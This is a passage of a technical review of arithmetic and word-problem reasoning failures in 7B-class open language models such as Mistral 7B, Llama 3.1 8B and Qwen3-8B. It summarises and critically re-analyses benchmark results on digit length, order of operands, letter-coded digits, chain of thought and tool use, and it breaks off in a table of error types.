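# Reasoning failures of 7B-class open language models on arithmetic, relation tracking, and default and counterfactual rules

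## The models and the three kinds of task

Language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download and run. Some of the most widely used open-weight models have roughly seven to nine billion parameters. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B belong to this 7B class. These models write working code, hold a conversation and do well on many standard benchmarks, but they also fail questions that look much easier than the benchmark questions they pass. Researchers have documented such failures in exact arithmetic, in following stated relations or changing values through a text, and in reasoning under rules that have exceptions or that the question has altered.

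### Tokens, parameters and memory

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a list of 32,000 tokens, while more recent lists run to 100,000 or 250,000. Models also differ in how they split numbers, which matters for arithmetic. Qwen models split a number into single digits, so 4738 becomes four tokens. Olmo 3 uses a list adapted from one of OpenAI's, which groups digits in threes from the left, so 4738 becomes 473 followed by 8.

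A model's parameters are stored in large tables. The model turns the incoming tokens into rows of numbers, multiplies these by one table after another (Mistral 7B has 32 layers of such tables) and ends with a probability for each token that could come next. Training sets the parameters, and ordinary use doesn't change them. An open-weight release may include little more than the parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "fully open" for models whose makers also publish the training data, the code and intermediate versions. This matters for failure tests because researchers can search the training data for the test questions only if the model is fully open.

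A 7B-class model can run on one consumer machine, though sometimes only at 4 bits per parameter. Makers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, as Mistral AI does for its open models. That is two bytes, so seven billion parameters take up 14 GB of memory. At 4 bits, they take up 3.5 GB. A graphics card for a home computer often has 8 to 16 GB. Hugging Face's guide *Optimizing LLMs for Speed and Memory* gives the same rule of thumb of two gigabytes per billion parameters at 16 bits, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB.

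Real files are somewhat larger than this arithmetic suggests. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 7B coding model from the Qwen family takes up 14.19 GiB (15.2 GB) at 16 bits and 4.36 GiB (4.7 GB) in a popular 4-bit format. The files are larger because the model has about 7.6 billion parameters and the 4-bit format keeps some of them at higher precision. Running the model also needs memory for the text being processed and for the software. In *Edge-Native Multimodal RAG*, Selim, Hamed and colleagues (2026) measured 3.70 GB for Mistral 7B at 4 bits, plus 0.40 GB for about 4,000 tokens of text and 2.84 GB for the graphics card's own software. Raschka cautions in *LLM Memory Calculator* that the sizes of the weights and the stored text are not enough to determine whether a model fits on a given card.

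The table lists the main models of this class in order of release. It gives the GSM8K score of each model's base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions. GSM8K is a benchmark of school math word problems.

| Model | Maker | Released | GSM8K | Score measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Meta | July 2023 | 16.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | September 2023 | 52.2% | Jiang and colleagues |
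| Gemma 2 9B | Google | June 2024 | 68.5% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | July 2024 | 56.4% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 79.9% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 84.5% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B | Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | 75.5% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 2026 | – | – |
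| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium | December 2026 | – | – |

The two groups of researchers used different procedures, so comparisons between their results, such as Mistral 7B against Llama 3.1 8B, are only rough. The differences within each group's results are large enough to take seriously. The best score in the class rose from about half to more than four fifths in less than two years, so a failure found in Llama 2 7B may be weak evidence about Qwen3-8B.

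### Versions of a model and ways of getting an answer

Most names in the table cover more than one model. A base model is trained only to continue text. OpenEuroLLM states in its *Prelude 9B* announcement that the model predicts the next token, has no conversational ability and should not be used as a chatbot without further training. Given a bare question, a base model may continue with a second question. Testers therefore put a few solved examples before the question, which is called few-shot prompting, and the model continues the pattern.

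An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and suitable replies. Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on public datasets and called it a simple and preliminary demonstration. Developers have since added stages such as training on pairs of better and worse replies and rewarding answers that a program can check. Ettinger and colleagues turned the Olmo 3 base model into an Instruct version, which gives short replies, and a Think version, which writes out long working before its answer. A score for "Olmo 3 7B" means little unless the reader knows which of these models the tester ran.

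The tester must also decide how to pick each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose that, after the question "What is 5 + 3?", a model assigns 0.7 to the token 8 and 0.2 to the token 9. Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always takes the most probable token, here 8. Temperature is the setting that controls how often less probable tokens are picked. Ordinary sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the model would reply 9 about one time in five. Greedy decoding makes a test repeatable, apart from small numerical differences between machines, but it doesn't show how probable the other tokens were. For the GSM8K scores they reported, Jiang and colleagues gave the model eight solved examples, sampled eight answers to each question and counted the most common one.

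A direct answer is a reply with no written working. Chain of thought is working that the model writes out before its answer. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it must produce the first digit of a direct answer in a single pass through its layers. Written steps give it more passes and leave intermediate results in the text for later steps to use. This is why a model may fail a sum in one format and get it right in the other.

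Qwen3-8B offers both behaviours in one model, as thinking and non-thinking modes. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the software switches thinking off by placing an empty thinking section at the start of the reply, and training has taught the model to respond straight after it. The smaller Qwen3 models learned the switch from the largest ones, partly by imitating their output. The two modes behave almost like separate systems, so the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) sensibly gives each its own table for the 32-billion-parameter model, with different rival models. In non-thinking mode, the visible reply can still contain steps, and a tester who wants none has to ask for the result alone or cut the reply short.

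The last choice is whether to use low-bit weights, which are parameters stored with fewer bits to save memory. This is usually called weight quantization. The software expands the weights again for the calculation, but the rounding errors remain. Hugging Face considers the effect of 8-bit or 4-bit storage small in general, because generated text changes only if a different token becomes the most probable, but it adds that 4-bit results can often differ from 8-bit or 16-bit ones. In its trial, a model with 15.5 billion parameters wrote the same Python function at 16 and 8 bits, and at 4 bits the output lost one word of formatting. That trial used a single prompt, and exact arithmetic is more sensitive to small changes because one changed digit makes the answer wrong.

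In a more worrying result from Selim and colleagues, a 4-bit Mistral 7B answered 35% of 50 mathematics questions correctly when given only the questions, and 92% when the prompt contained structured examples. They attribute the low score to the 4-bit storage. But they report no 16-bit score on the same questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of storage from that of the prompt. It does show that changing only the prompt can move a score by 57 points. Low-bit weights are also easy to use without noticing. The eighteen models of one to seven billion parameters in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) came from the library of Ollama, a program for running models at home, where the standard download typically has 4-bit or 8-bit weights.

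### A sample of each task

An arithmetic item can be as simple as "What is 4738 + 2694?" The answer is 7432, and three of the four columns produce a carry. The tester can lengthen the numbers or remove the carries and see where accuracy falls.

A relation task might state that Ruth is the mother of Omar, Omar is the father of Lena, and Lena is the mother of Tom, then ask how Ruth is related to Tom. She is his great-grandmother, which none of the sentences states. Such a series of stated relations is called a relation chain, and this one has three steps. A similar task is state tracking, which means following values that change as a text goes on. For example, a jar holds nine coins, Mia takes out four and then puts in two, and the question is how many coins it holds now.

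Items about rules come in two forms. In one, the rule allows exceptions. For example, "Shops in Arden usually open on Sundays, but bakeries in Arden do not. Hill's is a bakery in Arden. Does Hill's open on Sundays?" The answer is no, because the narrower rule overrides the general one. If we knew only that Hill's was a shop, "yes" would be the reasonable answer, and learning that it was a bakery would change the answer to "no". In the addition and family history examples, further true facts do not change the answer. Many items of this form have yes-or-no answers, which leaves them open to answer bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the question.

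In the other form the tester changes a familiar rule outright. "In base 9, what is 27 + 15?" has the answer 43, since a column now carries at nine, whereas the usual answer is 42. A model that replies 42 may have ignored the instruction, or it may have misunderstood what base 9 is. To tell these apart, testers add a comprehension check, an easier question about the changed rule, such as which number follows 8 in base 9. (It is 10.)

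### Two words with two meanings

Papers on these failures use "probe" in two senses. One is a set of simple questions with known answers, built to isolate one skill and more clearly called a diagnostic test. The other is an activation probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text) to find out what information they hold. A paper that "probes Llama 3.1 8B for family relations" may therefore report the model's answers to questions, or only an analysis of its activations. These methods measure different things, so an activation probe may find the right relation inside a model whose written reply is wrong.

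"Default" can also confuse readers because it has two meanings. In studies that change a task's rules, the default condition is the task under its usual rules, such as counting in base 10, and the counterfactual condition is the same task under different, stated rules. In logic, a default rule is a general rule that holds unless there is an exception, like the one about shops in Arden. Ordinary addition is a default condition but involves no default rule. "Default accuracy" is therefore unrelated to "accuracy on defaults", which measures reasoning with default rules.

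### Why researchers use simple generated questions

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, observe that research on such failures typically starts with a simple, intuitive test that exposes a glaring error, then uses larger evaluations to find out how general the error is. They count performance as a failure if it is plainly poor, or if it looks adequate but collapses under small changes. A short program that writes questions suits both the initial test and the larger evaluations.

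The program that picks the two numbers also adds them, so the answer key contains no mistakes. Hand-made benchmarks do contain mistakes, and Ettinger and colleagues note that scores on some of them level off near the limit set by errors in the key, so those scores can no longer distinguish better models.

The supply of new items is also nearly unlimited. If a benchmark question was in the training data, a correct answer may be mere recall, which is a concern with open-weight models whose makers do not disclose their data. A newly generated sum of two ten-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared anywhere before. Using more items reduces the effect of chance. For a model that gets about half its answers right, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way with 100 questions and one point with 10,000.

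These questions need very little outside knowledge. Jiang and colleagues found Mistral 7B less impressive on factual benchmarks than on reasoning, and attributed this to the limited amount that so few parameters can store. A 7B-class model that gets a history question wrong may lack the fact, but the question about Ruth and Tom contains everything needed to answer it except the meanings of a few kinship words.

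Models can also rank quite differently on generated questions than on written ones. Ettinger and colleagues ran twelve base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and on DeepMind's mathematics set, a collection of computer-generated school questions. Qwen3-8B led on both, with 84.5% and 47.7%. Gaperon 8B, a fully open model, came last on GSM8K with 30.0% but second on the generated set with 34.1%, well ahead of Olmo 3 7B at 23.7%. The generated set covers algebra and calculus as well as arithmetic, its questions are terse, and the models' training data differ, so these results are not enough to conclude that the other models had memorised GSM8K. Still, they do show that mathematical ability is not a single quantity for models of this size.

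A program that puts new names and numbers into one sentence pattern can produce a million items with little variety, and a model may do well or badly on them because of something peculiar to that pattern. Writing the same problem in several patterns guards against this, but it takes more work and makes the items less uniform.

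## Accuracy tests on bare addition, subtraction and multiplication

In a bare arithmetic test, the model gets two numbers and a sign, and its answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 such sums in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* to test whether models follow the rule for adding or reproduce patterns from their training text.

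### How Yan and colleagues built the test

The numbers in each sum lie between zero and 2^64, which has 20 digits. The set contains every pair of numbers up to 99, random pairs of equal-length numbers with 3 to 20 digits, and extra pairs from the upper part of the range. For every sum A + B it also contains B + A, which makes 50,000 mirrored pairs.

Yan and colleagues reason that a model that understands addition should pass three tests. Its accuracy should never rise as the numbers get longer, since each extra column adds a chance of error. It should get B + A right whenever it gets A + B right. It should also do equally well when letters replace the digits.

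The prompt included the words "Let's think step by step", so the models could write out their working, and the scores do not measure direct answering. For most open-weight models, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 0.7. They ran the commercial, reasoning and fine-tuned models on only a tenth of the set to save money.

The table shows the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned 7B-class models. Yan and colleagues tested only two of them on subtraction and multiplication.

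| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Addition in letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.6% | – | – | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 18.4% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.3% | – | – | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 43.9% | 17.3% | 0.6% |

All four models date from 2023 or 2024. The paper's abstract gives a range of 73.8% to 99.8% for addition, but that range excludes Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, so someone who read only the abstract would think small models add much better than they do. The subtraction and multiplication scores are averages that probably depend mostly on the problems with long numbers. If the operands ran to 20 digits, as in addition, many of the products had close to 40 digits. If the researchers reused the mirrored pairs for subtraction, half the answers were negative, which adds a source of error that addition lacks.

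### Accuracy by number of digits

Yan and colleagues report that many models follow a "drop-rebound" curve, in which accuracy falls for numbers of 4 to 6 digits, improves for 8 to 10 digits, and then falls again. They take this as evidence that the models have separate tricks for particular lengths. They print accuracy at each length for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they tested both on bare sums and on the same kind of sum inside a short story.

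| Digits | Bare sum | Sum in a story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 95.1% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 91.4% | 98.0% |
| 6 | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| 7 | 86.5% | 95.9% |
| 8 | 83.7% | 95.1% |
| 9 | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 86.6% |
| 11 | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| 12 | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| 13 | 79.0% | 82.1% |
| 14 | 75.8% | 83.4% |
| 15 | 71.3% | 79.6% |
| 16 | 67.9% | 80.4% |
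| 18 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 19 | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| 20 | 57.7% | 68.0% |

These detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B don't show the rebound, though other models may follow the drop-rebound curve. On bare sums, accuracy falls steadily to 9 digits, stays flat to 13 and then falls again. The only clear rise, at 20 digits, occurs because every 20-digit number below 2^64 begins with 1, so the leading column is always 1 + 1. The end of the table looks less reliable than the rest, since it has no 17-digit row and the 18-digit score is exactly 60.00% in both columns.

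Much of the Qwen curve fits a column-by-column procedure that occasionally makes errors. If errors in different columns are independent, accuracy at 16 digits should be about the square of accuracy at 8 digits. The square of 83.7% is 70.1%, and the model scored 67.9%. Squaring the 7-digit score gives 74.9% for 14 digits, and the model scored 75.8%. The flat stretch from 9 to 13 digits doesn't fit, because the same reasoning predicts a fall to about 71%. It still meets the researchers' criterion, which only rules out a rise.

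A real rebound would not prove their point either, because how a model splits numbers into tokens can make its accuracy uneven across lengths. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading 2025 models on adding two numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Like Olmo 3, it groups digits in threes, so any other length leaves a shorter group at the end. Many of its errors came from adding the numbers out of line, as if one had shifted by a few places. Llama 3 models also use tokens of up to three digits, so an uneven curve for Llama 3.1 8B could have the same cause. Qwen's single-digit tokens should not produce this pattern.

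*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) also points out that a test with longer numbers checks both the ability to represent a longer numeral and the ability to apply the addition procedure to it. A fall in accuracy with length could come from a failure of either.

### The same sum in the other order

Yan and colleagues counted a violation when a model got a sum right in one order and wrong in the other. They asked each question ten times and used two thresholds, at least five of the ten answers and all ten. The table gives the number of violating pairs out of 50,000 and includes a 70-billion-parameter model for comparison.

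| Model | Greedy, 5 of 10 | Greedy, all 10 | Sampled, 5 of 10 | Sampled, all 10 | Letters, 5 of 10 | Letters, all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11,918 | 4,783 | 1,678 | 1 | 41 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13,324 | 4,546 | 3,232 | 6 | 49 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7,442 | 3,402 | 3,961 | 151 | 302 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 5,086 | 1,771 | 1,122 | 81 |

The paper's text disagrees with this table in several places. It gives a violation rate of up to 20%, but 13,324 pairs is 27%. Its figures of 4,243 and 52 persistent violations for "some 7-8B Llama and Qwen models" are averages over the three small models, and the individual counts behind the second average range from 1 to 151. The text also reports no persistent violations on letters for the Llama models, but the table lists 81 for Llama 3.3 70B and about 20 for each of the two older 70B models.

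The greedy columns are also odd, because the counts differ by a factor of two to three between the two thresholds. Greedy decoding is repeatable, so the counts should be nearly the same. Either the runs varied far more than they should have, or the researchers did not count the way they describe.

The larger problem is that an inaccurate model will often fail this test even if the order of the numbers doesn't affect its answers. If Llama 3.1 8B, which is right 43.3% of the time, got each order right or wrong independently, it would get A + B right and B + A wrong in 0.433 × 0.567, or 24.6%, of pairs, which is about 12,300 out of 50,000. The actual count with greedy decoding is 13,324. The same calculation gives 11,000 for Llama 3 8B and 7,100 for Qwen2.5-7B, against counts of 11,918 and 7,442. If the test also counted pairs where only B + A was right, chance would produce nearly twice as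 many violations as were found. So the large counts result mostly from low accuracy, and a schoolchild who knows that order doesn't matter but makes mistakes when carrying would also produce them.

Persistent violations are better evidence of a real order effect, because a random slip is unlikely to occur in all ten samples of one order and none of the other. Sampling at temperature 0.7, Yan and colleagues found 1, 6 and 151 persistent violations in the small models, at most 0.3% of pairs, and 1,771 (3.5%) in Llama 3.3 70B. A model can have a persistent violation only if it gets one order right in all ten samples, which the small Llama models seldom do on long sums. This weakens the researchers' interpretation of the higher counts in larger models as a sign that scale does not bring understanding.

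### Letters in place of digits

In the letter version of the test, u stands for 0, d for 1, a for 2, i for 3, h for 4, v for 5, e for 6, y for 7, r for 8 and c for 9. The sum 47 + 38 becomes hy + ir, and the answer is rv. The prompt contains an addition table for the letters, instructions to work from right to left and carry, and two worked examples. The table lists each pair of letters only once, so a model has to look up i + h as h + i. The researchers made ten such codes.

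None of the small models reached 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, fell from 99.8% on digits to 7.5% on letters. The abstract wrongly gives 7.5% as an upper limit for all models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 16.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long working before answering, scored 56.0%.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models' skill depends on familiar digits, but the letter test also requires steps that ordinary addition does not. The model has to split a string of letters into columns, and tokenizers make this hard. In the code above, 4628 is "hear", which a tokenizer is likely to treat as one word. It then has to look up each column in a new table and write the result in the new alphabet. A mistake in any of these steps makes the answer wrong, even if the model adds perfectly.

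Accuracy by length suggests that these extra steps matter a great deal. Qwen2.5-7B got 29% of letter sums right when the numbers had one to three digits, but only 0.07% at four to six digits, where it got 92% of ordinary sums right. Another table in the paper, apparently for the same test, gives 55% and 24%, and the researchers do not explain the difference. So the model can do some short sums in letters, but its accuracy drops at much shorter lengths than it does with digits.

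Yan and colleagues also list a "map accuracy" of 0.57% for Qwen2.5-7B but don't define the term. If it measures how often the model translates correctly between digits and letters, the model fails at the notation itself, and its score on letter sums is hardly evidence about addition. But 0.57% is so close to that score (0.58%) that it may be another measure of the same failures. Asking the model to convert numerals from letters to digits would test the translation directly.

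Another experiment supports their conclusion better. They kept the digits but swapped their meanings so that, for example, 0 meant 1 and 1 meant 0. Qwen2.5-7B then got 1.3% of sums with one to three digits right and none of the longer ones. The model still gets one token per digit, so splitting a string into columns cannot be the obstacle, but it does have to set aside each digit's usual meaning. The result fits a skill that depends on familiar symbols, though this test also lacks a comprehension check, which here would be a separate score for reading the swapped digits.

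### Stating the rules and training further

Yan and colleagues tried three prompts that explained column addition and gave worked examples. They report that this lowered performance by 29.49%, citing Qwen2.5-7B as an example. That is close to the drop in the model's average carrying score, from 74.5% to 45.0%, so the figure is in percentage points and measures carrying rather than correct answers. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored the carrying by reading each solution and judging whether the carries were correct.

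The judge's scores depend on how a model presents its working, so a prompt that changes the layout can change the score without changing the arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right answer to 99.8% of sums, but the judge, Phi-4, approved its column-by-column addition in only 81.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 43.3% and 20.4%.

The layout in these prompts was also awkward for long numbers. One example adds 1996 and 126 by naming the ones, tens, hundreds and thousands places, then rebuilds the answer as 2 × 1000 + 1 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1. A model that copies this method for an 18-digit sum has to name 18 places and write out 18 products. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, and it need not mean that the model cannot use a stated rule. However, one of the three prompts slightly raised the carrying score of Llama 3 8B, from 15.9% to 16.7%. When the researchers instead told models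 to explain addition in their own words first, the score rose from 62.9% to 70.8% for Qwen2 7B but fell from 47.4% to 7.5% for the older Qwen1.5 7B.

Further training had much larger effects. After fine-tuning on ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B got 97.2% of them right, up from 83.0%. At 18 to 20 digits, it still got 86.8% right. A model of this size can apparently learn to add long numbers much more reliably than it does by default. But the training set covered every length in the test, so we can't tell whether the model could add longer numbers. In a related experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy still collapsed on longer sums after fine-tuning on arithmetic.

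The gain did not carry over to letters, where the fine-tuned Qwen scored 0.00%. Yan and colleagues also tried preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of right and wrong answers. The resulting model scored 95.3% on digits and 0.4% on letters. They credit preference training with better transfer than ordinary fine-tuning, but the untrained model had scored 0.6% on letters, so neither method helped there. Training on letter sums raised the letter score to 30.7%, almost all of it on numbers with fewer than ten digits, but reduced the score on ordinary sums to zero. It seems more likely that the model now replies in letters than that it has forgotten how to add.

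The models that transferred best to the letter task had not been trained on it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its "distilled" models by training smaller Llama and Qwen models on long written solutions from its reasoning model R1. The 8B Llama version scored 11.0% on letters and the 7B Qwen version scored 6.9%. Both scores are low, but they are more than ten times the 0.6% that Llama 3.1 8B scored. The researchers suggest that training on extended reasoning helps models abstract the rules of addition. It may also give them room to decode one letter at a time, which would again make notation the main difficulty. On ordinary sums, the distilled Qwen did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 74.8% against 83.0%.

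### Memorised patterns or a procedure that slips

Qwen2.5-7B gets four in five sums of two ten-digit numbers right, though it can have seen almost none of them in training. Small models therefore cannot be recalling whole answers and must be combining smaller pieces. Researchers disagree about what those pieces are and whether "pattern matching" is a good name for using them.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three by four. Each prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the models replied with greedy decoding and at most ten tokens, so they answered directly. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right and Qwen3.5-2B 56.4%, compared with 28.8% for Google's Gemma 4 E2B and 25.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. All of these models are smaller than 7B.

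When Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. In 92.7% of 3,542 errors, the wrong tens digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Recalling a similar product from memory would not explain this pattern. The model seems to work out the rough size of the answer and the parity of a digit more reliably than the digit itself. The effect was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it cannot explain how small models multiply in general.

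A model that has learned the basic rules can also fail on an altered task. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes a very small language model that learned every sum of two two-digit numbers but still fails on three-digit sums. Two-digit sums include all 200 cases that can occur in a column (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry), so the failure must come from the layout of the numbers and the way the columns fit together, not from a missing rule for any single column. Larger models also have trouble with carries. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), they appear to look only one column ahead for carries.

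Asking a model the same question many times can show whether its errors are slips or gaps in knowledge. If the model has probability p of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose two models each average 50% on a set of sums. If the first has a 50% chance on every sum, it will almost certainly solve them all at least once in 32 attempts. If the second always solves the same half and never solves the rest, it will still have solved only half after 32 attempts.

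*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 32 attempts at each addition and multiplication problem, with numbers of 1 to 10 digits in base 10 and base 7. The models included DeepSeek's distilled 7B and 8B models and Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. Some models with similar accuracy on the first attempt solved very different shares of the problems after repeated attempts. A single accuracy figure therefore doesn't distinguish models that make random errors from models that repeatedly fail the same problems.

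On this evidence, Yan and colleagues are right that the small models have no exact, general method of addition that works in any notation. Their stronger claim, that the models match surface patterns instead of following a procedure, goes beyond their data. For Qwen2.5-7B at least, the length and order results are close to what a procedure with random errors would produce, and the letter test cannot distinguish errors in adding from errors in reading a new script.

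### Length of output and newer models

Newer models in this class do better on simple arithmetic but write much longer replies. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 tasks, including adding, subtracting, multiplying, sorting, and finding the mean or the largest number in a list. The numbers lie between −1000 and 1000, and the lists have up to 64 entries, so the difficulty comes from many small steps, whereas Yan and colleagues used a few long numbers. A program generates new questions for each run, 42,000 for each open-weight model. The table gives the average accuracy over all 14 tasks and the average reply length.

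| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 27.7% | 207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.8% | 366 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B Instruct | 60.7% | 412 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 61.4% | 287 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 3,028 |
| Qwen3-8B, at most 1,024 tokens | 28.4% | 791 |

Qwen3-8B scored 21 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B and wrote more than ten times as much. When the researchers capped its replies at 1,024 tokens, it scored about as well as Mistral 7B. They describe this as an accuracy collapse caused by a lack of adaptive stopping, which fairly describes the model's habits. The lower score is weaker evidence about its arithmetic ability, because many of the capped replies must have ended before the answer. Under the cap, Qwen3-8B followed the format instruction 42% of the time, down from 92%.

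Srivastava and colleagues argue that long reasoning often fails to help with basic maths. Their main example is Phi-4, which scored 78.9% with 379 tokens per reply, while the version trained for long reasoning scored 72.2% with 6,066. But the smaller models they tested did better with reasoning. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, rose from 54.6% to 70.2% with reasoning training, and Qwen3-8B scored far higher than every older model of its size in their table. Letting a 7B-class model write out its reasoning is therefore the better choice when correct answers matter.

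The researchers' Overthinking Score combines accuracy and reply length in one number. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy A and efficiency E, 2AE/(A + E), which is low if either is low. Efficiency is E = 1 − (T − Tmin)/(Tmax − Tmin), where T is a model's average reply length and Tmin and Tmax are the shortest and longest averages in the study. In the main results table, the older Qwen2.5-7B scores higher than Qwen3-8B (0.750 versus 0.704), but in the appendix it scores lower (0.568 versus 0.615). Because the difference between the models is so small, accuracy and length are more informative when reported separately.

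The same study tested Qwen2.5-7B at several precisions on the same tasks, a comparison missing from the work of Selim and colleagues on 4-bit Mistral 7B. The model scored 61.4% at 16 bits, 60.6% at 8 bits and 58.0% at 4 bits. Low-bit weights reduce accuracy on simple arithmetic somewhat, but the loss is small compared with the differences between models or between prompts.

Average scores also hide basic mistakes. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows Qwen3-8B working out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. The model gets both partial products right, 558 and 4340, but gives their sum as 4858 instead of 4898. The wrong digit, 5, is odd like the correct digit, 9, as in the errors that Bolton and colleagues found, though a single example may be coincidence. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model got the sum right.

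Multiplication remains hard even for much larger models when they do not write out their steps. Most of the models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but even the leading models cannot solve five-digit ones. Qwen3.5-2B, answering directly, got 26.5% of the three-digit problems right.

### Giving the model a calculator

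In practice, a language model mostly doesn't need to add by itself, because the program around it can let it run code or call a calculator, which makes no mistakes. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system in their study to stay close to 100% accuracy on long additions. It usually wrote a short Python script for each sum.

It still made errors, sometimes because it answered without running any code and sometimes because it miscopied the result. Smaller models have more trouble with tools. Srivastava and colleagues gave models a calculator and two ways to run code on their basic maths tasks. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 74.8% to 89.7% and Phi-4's from 78.9% to 83.1%. Models below 14 billion parameters failed mostly by writing incomplete expressions, such as a multiplication that ended in a dangling sign, or by choosing the wrong tool, such as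 a calculator for a puzzle that needed a program. Among open-weight models, they report scores with tools only for those with at least 14 billion parameters, so the size of the gain for a 7B-class model is uncertain.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model also has to set up a calculator tool. Even then, a model that writes 3,000 tokens of working does many small additions and may not call the tool for each.

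Bie and colleagues accept that tools or special training could probably fix addition. They study sums because the right answer is certain and errors are easy to classify, and the same weakness may affect tasks for which there is no calculator. A calculator also works only on the expression it receives. If a shop sells pens in packs of six and a customer needs 20, the model has to decide to divide and round up before any tool can help, and bare sums do not test that decision.

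## Word problems that are reworded, chained, repeated or audited

A model can get the problem about the customer who needs 20 pens wrong by choosing the wrong calculation, such as multiplying by six, or by choosing the right one and making an arithmetic mistake. A score based only on final answers does not distinguish these errors. Most of the tests below start from GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic, and change the problem or the scoring to show more about what went wrong.

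### Reading the problem and doing the sum

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models can set up a calculation and whether they can carry it out. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The models had to solve the whole problem in one version, calculate 12 × (50/60) without the story in another, and read the story but give only the expression in a third. In a fourth version, Weng earns x dollars an hour and works y minutes, so the answer is x × (y/60) and there is nothing to calculate.

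With direct answers, Llama 3 8B gave the right expression for 45.7% of the lettered problems and Qwen2.5-7B for 61.5%. Both did worse on the ordinary problems. Writing out the working raised their scores on those by 64.8 and 68.5 points, so their direct answers were right at most 35.2% and 31.5% of the time. It also added 64.8 and 60.5 points on the bare expressions, but only 11.0 and 13.2 on the lettered problems. Cheng and colleagues conclude that calculation limits direct answers, and that chain of thought mainly helps with calculation.

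This is convincing for multi-step problems, where a model answering directly has to finish every step before it writes the first digit. On a set of one-step problems, even the smallest models tested did well on the calculation but often did worse at setting it up. Chain of thought didn't make the setup reliable. Llama 3 8B still got 43% wrong on the problems that used letters instead of numbers, though letters may be harder to handle.

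Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated errors of method from errors of calculation or copying in models' step-by-step solutions. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new numbers at six levels of size, the largest from one million to ten million, with 5,000 problems at each level. When a model's final answer was wrong, GPT-4o rewrote the model's solution as a short program, and the researchers ran it. If the program gave the right answer, the model had used the right method but miscalculated or miscopied a number. Otherwise, the method was wrong. GPT-4o saw only the numbers from the question, because it tended to correct faulty methods when it saw the whole question. The researchers checked 200 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 197.

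| Model | Numbers in the problem | Wrong method | Right method, wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | original | 29% | 12% |
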